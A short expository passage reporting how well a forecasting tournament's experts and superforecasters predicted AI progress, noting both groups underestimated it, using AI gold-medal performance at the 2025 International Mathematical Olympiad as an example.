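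By 2025 the institute could check the tournament's shorter-range forecasts. Experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate, and people more worried about extinction had done neither better nor worse than the rest. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. Experts had given an AI an 8.6 percent chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and superforecasters had given it 2.3 percent. Two companies' systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.
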